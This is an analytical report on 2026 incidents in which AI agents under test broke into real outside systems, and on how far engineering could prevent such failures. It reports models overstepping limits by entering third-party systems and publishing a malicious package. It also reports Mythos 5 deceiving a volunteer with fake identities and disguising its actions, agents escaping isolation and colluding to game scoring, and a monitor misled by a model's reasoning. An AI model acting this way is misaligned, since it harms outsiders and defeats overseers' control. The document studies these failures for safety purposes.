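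That search missed a set of runs. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting records for METR, the independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. Software flagged 9.2 million records (about 2%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is a good sign, but four cases are too few to estimate how many similar ones the scan would miss.

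| Model | Other faults in the exercise | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for giving up did not work | Entered an outsider's machine and read one person's information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The made-up company shared its name with a real one | Broke into the real company's site in four separate runs and took data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None reported | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then entered a security company's database |
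| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped |

The library removed the package from Mythos 5 less than an hour after it appeared, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages to check them.

### The checks that Anthropic and Irregular missed

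The exercises ran normally despite the open network, and nobody saw an error. Anthropic writes that careful checks of every route to the internet, live monitoring or a closer reading of the logs could have exposed the problem. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards, and its monitoring was weakest for tests that outside partners ran.

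The prompts made the error worse because they stated that Claude had no internet access and did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic now asks its partners to write boundaries as instructions, for example by telling the model not to use the internet. That instruction still applies if someone leaves the network open, whereas a statement that there is no access becomes false and may mislead the model.

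Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the shared company name to "human oversight". Irregular normally checks that its made-up names don't belong to anyone, but missed this one because the real site was little known. It says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot in the logs because a security exercise is full of activity that looks like an attack. Irregular writes that the problem came from a single scenario. This fits the Opus 4.7 incident but is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, which describes a different scenario for each of the first three incidents.

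OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also attacked a real website in one of Irregular's exercises after mistaking it for the made-up target, and ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* links Irregular to a similar disclosure by Meta. Irregular argues that the incident reveals nothing notable about any one model, because the site was poorly protected and most leading models could break into it. This is a good argument about the models' abilities but a weaker one about their behavior, since several models can learn the same bad habit. Irregular's instructions had also given the target's addresses on the private network, so the models had some reason to doubt that a public website was part of the exercise.

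### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (Alignment is how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers want.) The prompts included instructions to attack a target and a statement that the models had no internet access, so Anthropic thought it arguably reasonable for the models to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic also took some comfort from the newest of the three models it had studied, an internal research model, which stopped by itself after recognizing a real company.

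By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming both operational security and the models. Its September assessment named two problems in the models' behavior. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still held that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended.

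Between July and September, Anthropic learned more about the models, while the facts about the network stayed the same. It conceded that its first report had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

### Rerunning the incidents with edited evidence

Much of the new evidence came from resampling. Researchers take a record of an agent's reasoning, its actions and their results, cut it off at some point, edit the evidence in it and let the model continue from there many times. They check whether the model acts differently than when it continues from the unedited record.

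An agent might read a banner saying that a customer database is live and delete the records in 80% of reruns. If a clearer banner lowers this to 10%, the agent had probably misunderstood the first one. If the agent responds to the clearer banner by writing that the database may be live, but still deletes the records 80% of the time, then recognizing that possibility doesn't affect what it does.

| Model | Carried on, unedited record | After a weaker edit | After a blunt edit |
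|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5 | about 45% | about 45% | 0% |
| Internal research model | 94.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 69% | 23% | 0% |

The edits and the definition of carrying on differ between models, so the table is useful only for comparing figures within a row.

For Mythos 5, the weaker edit added signs that the system was real, such as genuine security certificates. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went outside the exercise about as often as before. The blunt edit stated that the machine was live on the public internet. After this edit, the model always abandoned its original plan to publish the package, but in 22% of reruns it then looked for a simulated place to publish it.

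Anthropic also showed each result from the incident separately to other copies of Mythos 5. These copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly identified only 1% that way during the incident. Some of this gap may be reasonable, because the copies were not given the prompt's false claim about internet access. The gap in a third experiment is harder to justify. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the exercise came last in its input, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

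The internal research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it had seemed in July. When Anthropic reran the model from that point in the record, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, and never when the company's name looked fake. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely. But when the researchers added a way to give up without a penalty, the model always took it within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

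Opus 4.7 identified the company it was attacking as real and treated it as having agreed to take part. Further evidence that the company was real therefore barely changed how often the model engaged with the site (67% of reruns, compared with 69% without that evidence). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read the site. An explicit prohibition reduced the rate to zero.

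Resampling gives limited evidence about cause. The reruns began partway through the record, after the model had already misbehaved, and that earlier misbehavior may have encouraged more. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the results of each action, and language models did much of the grading. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between edited and unedited records than in the absolute rates. The experiments don't show what would have happened if the prompt had been truthful from the start.

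### Repeating the exercise in a simulation

To study complete runs, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

Anthropic warns against reading these results as rates for ordinary use. The program that ran the simulation was meant to provoke misbehavior, and nobody knows how often real tasks create similar conditions. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because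 of improved training or because they realize they are being tested.

The results don't show steady progress either. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both older than Mythos 5, took severely harmful actions in 21% and 22% of runs. Mythos 5 was unusually bad on this test, and the newer models were no better than those two older models.

Anthropic could not find a single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it identified a decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions, and only one was trained on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. Anthropic released the other version because staff found it more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse, a choice it now calls a mistake. In a later experiment, more training on such tasks lowered the average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8, on a scale where 1 is best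 and 10 is worst.

Ordinary errors in training tasks may also have played a part. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks in which it was possible to cheat. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the production models tested did. This makes it plausible that faulty tasks can teach behavior that later makes a faulty network dangerous. The direct evidence for Mythos 5 is weaker, because biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on.

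### When internet access was deliberate

A test by the UK AI Security Institute helps separate the effect of the false prompt from that of the model. The institute deliberately gave seven models internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI's account of the test, the prompt listed the networks the models could attack and several systems they could not, but did not specify how they could use the internet.

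In its incident report, the UK AI Security Institute describes 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public project, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

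Mythos 5 therefore acted against outsiders even without a false claim about internet access. The institute's exercise had its own fault, since some prompts wrongly led the model to believe no permitted solution existed, but the behavior also appeared in runs without this fault. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also reports ambiguities in how the organizations involved expected the tests to run.

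The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models suggests that learned behavior mattered, but the evidence is weaker than the counts suggest. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The institute also can't say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

Anthropic found that Claude never tried to hide its actions in the four Irregular incidents. But when someone challenged the malicious code in the institute's test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

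### When the models broke through isolation

In Irregular's exercises, a route to the internet was already open, but in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had blocked internet access and its models found a way around the block. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models combined previously unknown flaws in a service that the test machines shared. Those flaws were also conventional faults, but they stayed dormant until the models searched for them.

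Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarizes findings by METR and Redwood Research about some 1,200 agents that communicated without permission and aimed to cheat. Within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked on every task, then they spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

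This is strong evidence of an alignment failure, but the surrounding software made a large difference. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, running a model with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI's monitors for the models' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face, but the company had not been running them on these tests.

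### Infrastructure failures or alignment failures

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the Irregular incidents to infrastructure rather than to "a model deciding to break out". There is a good case for this, since all four incidents came from one partner's exercises, the models had instructions to attack something, and closing the network would have protected every victim. But the idea that the models simply believed their prompts doesn't fit Opus 4.7, which recognized that the company was real, and fits Mythos 5 poorly.

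The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* instead lists Anthropic's incidents alongside the Hugging Face attack as warning signs about the models. The resampling results and the UK test support this view, since Mythos 5 continued despite signs of possible harm and acted against outsiders even when it had been given internet access deliberately. Still, using access that was left open by mistake is weaker evidence of misalignment than bypassing a security control, and ComplexDiscovery rightly warns against conflating the two.

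By the counterfactual test, both causes were probably necessary. Isolation would almost certainly have prevented the harm with the same models. A model that stopped to ask when it saw signs of a real system would also have prevented it, even on the open network. Since either fix would have prevented all four incidents, each accounts for 100% of the harm, and shares that total 200% can't be used to divide the blame.

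The incidents differ in how far the infrastructure and the model were each at fault. The one involving the early version of Opus 4.6 is the closest to a pure infrastructure failure, because the model tried to give up eight times and a working command for doing so would probably have ended its run before it reached anyone. The evidence against the model is strongest in the Mythos 5 incident, where the model's reasoning also undermined one of Anthropic's defenses. When Anthropic later tested a monitor on the record of the incident, the monitor was misled by the model's claim that everything was simulated and flagged only about 1% of its actions. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

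Nearly all the evidence about the models' behavior in the Irregular incidents comes from Anthropic. The September findings are at least admissions, and Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 record so that others can check the analysis. It has also given METR access to records and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, but METR seems not to have published its findings. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is separate and based only on Anthropic's August risk report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigations to establish what "motives" led to the misbehavior and how training and deployment produced them. Anthropic has offered a partial explanation of the motives,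 but its search of Mythos 5's training did not settle how they arose.

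## How much of the risk better engineering would remove

A sealed network would have protected every organization that Claude models entered during Irregular's exercises, whatever the models had learned. Most of the other incidents also had a remedy that engineers already knew. The table pairs each preventive practice with one that would only have shortened the incident or limited the damage. The last column rates how likely it is that the preventive practice would have worked if the company had been using it.

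| Incident | Would have prevented it | Would only have limited it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | A new flag instead of a reused one | A limit on orders leaving the router | High |
| Ariane 5 | A test with the new rocket's trajectory | Nothing once in flight | High |
| Therac-25 in Tyler | Hardware that blocks the beam | Stopping treatments after the first overdose | High |
| CrowdStrike | Running the new rule in the real sensor | Staged rollout | High |
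| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Testing the proxy with an oversized file | Staged rollout | High |
| Firebase | Running existing apps with the new settings | Automatic rollback | High |
| Google Play's missing features | Shared code for training and serving | Comparing logs with training data | Medium |
| Equifax | Scoring one credit file as of two dates | Faster rollback | High |
| ChatGPT's exposed titles | Checking who owns cached data | Staged rollout | High |
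| Claude's misrouted requests | Test questions sent through the router | Separate scores for each server group | Medium |
| Claude's Thai characters | Checking output for unexpected characters | The same check on live answers | Medium |
| Claude's dropped tokens | Testing token selection on the real chips | Matching complaints with recent changes | Low |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | A three-message test after a simulated break | Monitoring cache misses | High |
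| Claude Code's word limit | Broader evaluations | Staged rollout | Medium |
| Grok, May 2025 | Software that requires a second approval | Live monitoring | Medium |
| Grok, July 2025 | Comparing the full prompt with the approved one | Automatic rollback | High |
| Gemini's images | Asking for a few dozen historical scenes | A switch for the feature | High |
| Copilot's confidential emails | Testing retrieval with labelled emails in every folder | Logging which emails it reads | High |
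| gpt-oss on Azure | Checking that the effort setting has an effect | Outside benchmarks | High |
| Kimi K2 on vLLM | Comparing prompts with the developer's own | Outside tests of tool calls | High |
| GPT-2's reversed sign | Scoring one liked and one disliked text | A stop button for labelers | High |
| Reward code that read Claude's reasoning | A unique string placed in the reasoning | Reading random samples | Medium |
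| Irregular's open network | Testing the isolation before each run | Live monitoring | High |
| Hugging Face attack | Test machines with no shared service | Running the monitors OpenAI already had | Low |

Claude's dropped-token bug gets a low rating because it appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding code, so a test could easily have missed it. The Hugging Face attack also gets a low rating because models that had already broken through one barrier might have found a way around another. Anthropic never published how much worse its misrouted answers were, so outsiders can't tell whether test questions would have revealed the problem.

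Most of the preventive practices take little effort. Redwood Research, for example, thought a process to catch errors like the one in Claude's reward code would take a couple of weeks to build. But the table may make nearly everything in it look more avoidable by competent engineers than it was, because anyone who fills in such a table already knows what went wrong.

### Hindsight and untested remedies

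Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once something has happened, that it was easier to foresee than it was. In an essay on accidents, Cook warns that it distorts how investigators judge the people involved. It also distorts judgments about tests. Suppose a service has 300 settings, and changing two particular settings together causes a crash. An engineer can write a test for that pair in ten minutes after the crash. Testing all 44,850 possible pairs beforehand, at ten minutes each, would have taken one person nearly four years of full-time work.

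The ratings in the table therefore assume that someone would have thought to apply the practice to the right part of the system. That is likely for a practice that doesn't require guessing the fault, such as running every new rule file in the real program before release. It is much less likely for scoring a credit file as of two dates, a test that seems obvious mainly because of what happened at Equifax.

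Another weakness of postmortem remedies as evidence is that companies choose them to fit the last failure and usually announce them before anyone can see whether they work. A quiet period afterwards is little proof that a remedy worked. A company that has a major outage every two years on average, at random times, has a 37% chance of having none in the next two years even if its remedy does nothing. A remedy can also work but be too narrow, as when Knight fixed the system that had failed in 2011 and a different one failed the next year.

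### Simple tests and catastrophic failures

Stronger evidence comes from practices tried on a random sample of failures. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 severe failures of five widely used systems for storing and processing data. It classed 48 of them as catastrophic because most or all users lost their data or their normal access to the system.

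In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an earlier error that it could have survived, and then handled it badly.

| Mistake in handling the error | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---:|
| Trivial, such as ignoring the error | 35% |
| Specific to the system, but easy to expose | 23% |
| Complex | 34% |
| None | 8% |

In one trivial case, programmers had left only a log message and the comment "TODO" where error-handling code should have been. The omission hung jobs across a cluster of 4,000 machines. Running the faulty lines even once would have exposed the mistakes in the second row. One of the complex failures began when a computer with faulty memory reported almost every block of data it read as corrupt. The central server accepted these reports and marked good data as lost for everyone.

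The first two rows together give the study's main result, which is that simple tests or careful reviews would have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures. Hindsight affects this figure less than the table of incidents, because engineers can follow the rule "run every line of error-handling code at least once" without knowing where the bug is. Cloudflare's November outage fits the pattern, because the proxy crashed on an error that its own code had detected.

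Yuan and colleagues also built Aspirator, a program that searches code for the trivial mistakes. They estimate that it would have prevented over 30% of the catastrophic failures. They ran it on nine systems whose developers already used other bug-finding tools, and it reported 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices. Developers had fixed or confirmed 143 of these by publication. This is good evidence that the tool finds real mistakes, though nobody knows how many of them would have caused an outage.

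The 58% is based on only 48 cases, so sampling error alone gives it a margin of about 14 percentage points either way, and 21 of the cases came from one database, HBase. The blog post *Paper review* points out that the study concentrates on error handling and doesn't analyze the root causes of the failures. Better error handling would have kept Cloudflare's network running, for instance, but the company's database would still have produced a bad file.

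For AI systems, the main limitation is how a catastrophe is defined. Of the 198 failures, 44 produced wrong results, but only one of those was among the 48 classed as catastrophic. The 58% figure is therefore almost no evidence about a server that stays up but gives worse answers.

### Configuration checks and staged rollouts

Automatically rejecting invalid settings, a common configuration check, could have stopped at most about 7% of the 198 failures that Yuan and colleagues studied. They found that 23% of the failures needed a configuration change to occur, but only 30% of those changes involved a wrong setting. The rest were mostly valid changes that turned on a rarely used feature. To catch more of the failures, engineers would have had to run the program with the new settings. The true share of wrong settings is probably higher, because the sample came from bug trackers and users tend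 to report configuration mistakes elsewhere.

Wrong settings were more common in Microsoft's language model service. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* attributes 81% of the model configuration incidents, or about 20 of the 156 incidents overall, to missing or incorrect headers (the labels that tell a server how to handle a request). Microsoft adopted a standard header format and began checking headers automatically. The study reports fewer server errors during deployments afterwards but gives no figure.

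Some long requests timed out while the model was still working on them, so Microsoft made changes such as sending answers in pieces, which keeps the connection active. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. The researchers checked that no other fix overlapped with these changes, but they chose the customer as an illustration and had no comparison group. Timeouts of the same type still accounted for 16 of the 156 severe incidents in the next three months.

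The evidence for staged rollouts is mostly indirect. The CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Firebase outages all spread through a route without stages, although CrowdStrike and Cloudflare released their ordinary software gradually. This may be because companies make more changes by the unstaged route. If a company made ten times as many changes by that route as by the staged one, about ten in eleven of its outages would come from it even if staging had no effect. None of the three postmortems gives the number of changes made by each route.

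A better argument for releasing changes in stages is that it limits the damage even if nobody predicted the fault, as long as the fault appears early.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

In formal verification, engineers define mathematically what a program should do and then prove that the code always does it. The proof can cover every possible input, while testing only shows that the program works for the inputs someone tried. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof.

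The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. The paper *seL4* describes a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code always behave as their specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years and was 200,000 lines long, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), so few companies could have afforded one.

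AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which try to crash a library by feeding it large numbers of strange inputs. Claude then proved that no input could cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 entry points in the libraries and inputs of up to 64 MB. An input that large has more than 500 million bits, so testing could never try every possible input.

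The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). In the same report, the proofs total about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Nobody will read that much, so confidence has to come from the proof checker and the much shorter statement of what Claude proved.

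This kind of proof would have suited the CrowdStrike bug well, because any attempt to prove that no rule file could crash the sensor would have failed at the missing 21st value.

A proof can't help with problems outside its assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind its proofs. Engineers have to trust the hardware, about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM chips, and another 1,200 lines that run when the system starts. On some chips they no longer have to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool verifies its output. Even a perfect proof's guarantees could fail if a core computed 1.1⁵³ wrongly or a device wrote directly to memory when it shouldn't. Proving Knight's new router code correct would not have stopped the eighth server from running the old code.

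Assumptions about the outside world are just as dangerous. Ariane 5's engineers could have correctly proved that their number conversion would never fail as long as horizontal speed stayed within Ariane 4's range. The rocket would still have exploded, because its horizontal speed exceeded that range.

The specification can also leave out what users care about. An image library that always returned a blank picture could still be proved never to crash. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that engineers should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. He says that seL4 and similar systems had bugs despite years of outside scrutiny, and that AI now produces proofs far faster than people can examine the definitions behind them.

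Even so, attempting a proof can be useful even if it is never finished. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. A few short prompts led to 16 fixes, some for bugs that depended on timing. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that specifications still need experts. But they are probably right that a model that writes both the specification and the proof can make the same mistake in each.

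### The case for ordinary reliability engineering

At least 60% of the outages in Google's old machine learning pipeline had causes unrelated to machine learning. Engineers have spent decades learning to manage such causes, so Google's reliability engineers have good reason to be optimistic. McGlohon concludes that machine learning systems are weird, "but no more than other systems we deal with".

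The talk recommends four practices, none of which requires understanding what a model has learned. Engineers should make failures obvious, validate every change to programs and data before it goes live, agree with data owners on when the data has to arrive, and plan for the backlog that builds up when a pipeline stops. Planning for a backlog means slowing the flow of new work, processing the most important jobs first and keeping enough spare machines to catch up.

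The table of incidents supports this view. None of the preventive practices it lists involves retraining a model, and a company could use most of them without knowing in advance what the fault would look like. For example, comparing the prompt a model receives with the one it should receive would have caught both the Kimi template bug and the deprecated instructions in Grok's prompt.

The optimistic view is weakest on McGlohon's first practice. An alarm can make a stopped pipeline obvious, but engineers can only flag a slightly worse answer if they have some way to recognize it, which is much harder with a chatbot than with a model whose predictions later turn out right or wrong.

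### Correct software in an unsafe system

Leveson objects that software can do exactly what its specification says and still cause an accident. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she gives the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. The probable cause was that the landing legs shook as they unfolded, and the software treated the resulting sensor signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. Fixing component faults would not have prevented this, because the legs worked normally and the software responded to the signals as its programmers had been told it should.

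Some AI incidents have the same form. Claude Code's word limit, for example, worked as specified and still made the models' code worse.

Leveson thinks engineering can help here. She wants engineers to start from the accidents they must avoid and work out which limits on the whole system would prevent them. This approach fits AI agents well, since a limit on deletions protects a database whether the software or the model is at fault. Such a limit is much harder to write for medical advice, where the harm depends on how the reader understands the words.

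The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and are tightly coupled, so that one step leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. He also thought that adding safety devices can increase the risk, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

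Claude dropped tokens because two bugs interacted. A workaround for one had hidden the other, and fixing the first exposed the second. Safety measures also contributed to some of the older accidents. Ariane's guidance unit shut down to protect the rocket from random hardware errors, Google's emergency switches crashed the apps they were meant to protect, and Knight's rollback spread the fault to seven more servers.

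But Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, and companies can choose how tightly to couple their systems. A staged rollout delays a change's full effect. Keeping the last good file, as Cloudflare now does, lets one part of a system fail without stopping the next. If Perrow is right, such measures should help more than another round of testing, because they also work against interactions nobody has thought of. They will help least against an AI agent that deliberately searches for those interactions, as OpenAI's models did before they attacked Hugging Face.

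A third objection is that nobody can write an exact specification for a good answer. Keles compares databases to a car's engine and user interfaces to its seat. Engineers can define precisely what an engine must do, but whether a seat is comfortable depends on the person sitting in it. Most chatbot answers are more like the seat. A request for a kind letter to a landlord, for example, has thousands of acceptable answers, while "Is 91 prime?" has only one correct answer.

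This objection only partly limits what engineers can test, because the software around a model has many exact requirements, such as keeping the most probable token and returning each answer to the person who asked. Engineers can test or prove that the software meets these requirements without judging the quality of the answer.

### Whether review keeps up with AI-written code

All these practices take people's time, and AI now produces changes much faster than people can review them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code). By April 2026, ten months later, the developers had roughly reached the target, and about 90% of pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

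| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, yet the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

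If the company makes three times as many changes and reverses about the same share, it reverses about three times as many. Suppose a team made 1,000 changes a month, 2% of them faulty, and caught half of the faulty ones in review. Ten faults a month would get through. With 3,000 changes and the same fault rate, the team would have to catch 83% of the faulty ones to keep the number at ten.

A count of reversals also includes only the faults that somebody noticed. Google Play's six-month-old table and Equifax's fixed date would not have appeared in that count until long after the change. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. They also found that developers were making 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, but they could not tell whether the fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones.

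Studies disagree about how much public code people review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes that did. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46% for the others. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written by a person and an AI together were closed without any explicit review.

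*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) is more encouraging, perhaps partly because it gave each project equal weight so that the largest wouldn't dominate. In its sample, the share of AI agents' changes that nobody reviewed fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for changes by people. Among projects that skipped some reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Reviewing bug fixes more often than tests is a sensible way to save time, as long as nobody relies on the unreviewed tests to catch bugs.

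AI can also do some of the checking. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it write review comments by itself. Claude's proofs and the 16 fixes to the Agent SDK show that AI can find bugs people have missed. But both human and automated reviewers missed the bug that made Claude Code lose its reasoning.

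The best evidence from inside an AI company suggests checking fell behind for a time. Anthropic writes that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments (the tasks and scoring code for reinforcement learning) faster than its systems could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the software. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and wrong settings, and put them back only after fixing them. It traced the accidental training on Claude's reasoning to several misconfigurations in the same software, where messy code had built up.

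Better detection solved only part of the problem, because reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in use. A company that can stop work for a month can catch up, but it loses a month of progress each time, and its competitors may not stop.

### Ranges by type of harm

How much risk better engineering would remove depends on the type of harm, so no single percentage could describe it. The mix of causes also varies a lot over time. *Forecasting Extreme Production Outages in Agile, Big Data and Machine Learning Services* (2025) analyzed three years of incidents at services with billions of users. It found that outages from a particular type of cause often came in more extreme bursts than outages as a whole, so a cause's share of outages in one year may not reliably predict its share in the next.

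The ranges below are rough judgments of the share of incidents that mature engineering practice would prevent, compared with what companies were doing at the time.

| Type of harm | Share prevented |
|---|---:|
| Outages and crashes | 30% to 70% |
| Worse answers caused by faulty servers, data or harnesses | 25% to 50% |
| Bad behavior that faulty code trains into a model | 1% to nearly 100% |
| Reckless actions by agents | 33% to 67% |
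| Harmful answers from a model that runs as intended | close to 0% |

For outages, the lower figure is what Aspirator would have prevented without anyone having to guess where the bugs were. The upper figure is near the top of the margin of error around Yuan and colleagues' 58%. Staged rollouts and rollback would also make many of the remaining outages smaller. A company that already tests its error handling well has less to gain.

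The second range is based on the table of incidents, which includes eight conventional faults that made results worse without stopping the service. Four of them have a preventive practice rated high. Half is probably too optimistic for such faults in general, because the table contains only those that somebody eventually found, so the lower figure is a quarter. Regular comparisons with a trusted reference would shorten many of the faults that prevention misses.

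The estimate for training faults has the widest range because it depends heavily on how often the faults occur. The low end is roughly the chance that reading 100 random samples would have revealed the smaller error in Claude's reward code, and the high end is roughly the chance for the larger error. Automated tests can catch rare errors more reliably than reading samples if engineers already know what kind of error to look for.

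Ordinary engineering can do almost nothing about harmful answers from a model that runs as intended, because there is no fault to remove. A filter may block some of the answers, and a spending limit may reduce the money lost to a bad decision, but the model will keep making the same mistakes.

The range for agents comes from only three groups of incidents in 2026. Isolation would have prevented the incidents in Irregular's exercises. It might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, if OpenAI had removed the shared service and the models had found no other way out. It would not have helped in the UK AI Security Institute's test, which deliberately gave the models internet access. As models get better at finding unknown flaws, the same level of isolation will stop fewer of them. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model under test try to escape before the real exercise begins, under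 close supervision and inside a second sealed environment. This should expose the flaws the model can find that day, but a model that escapes in one run in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of not escaping in any of the first 100.
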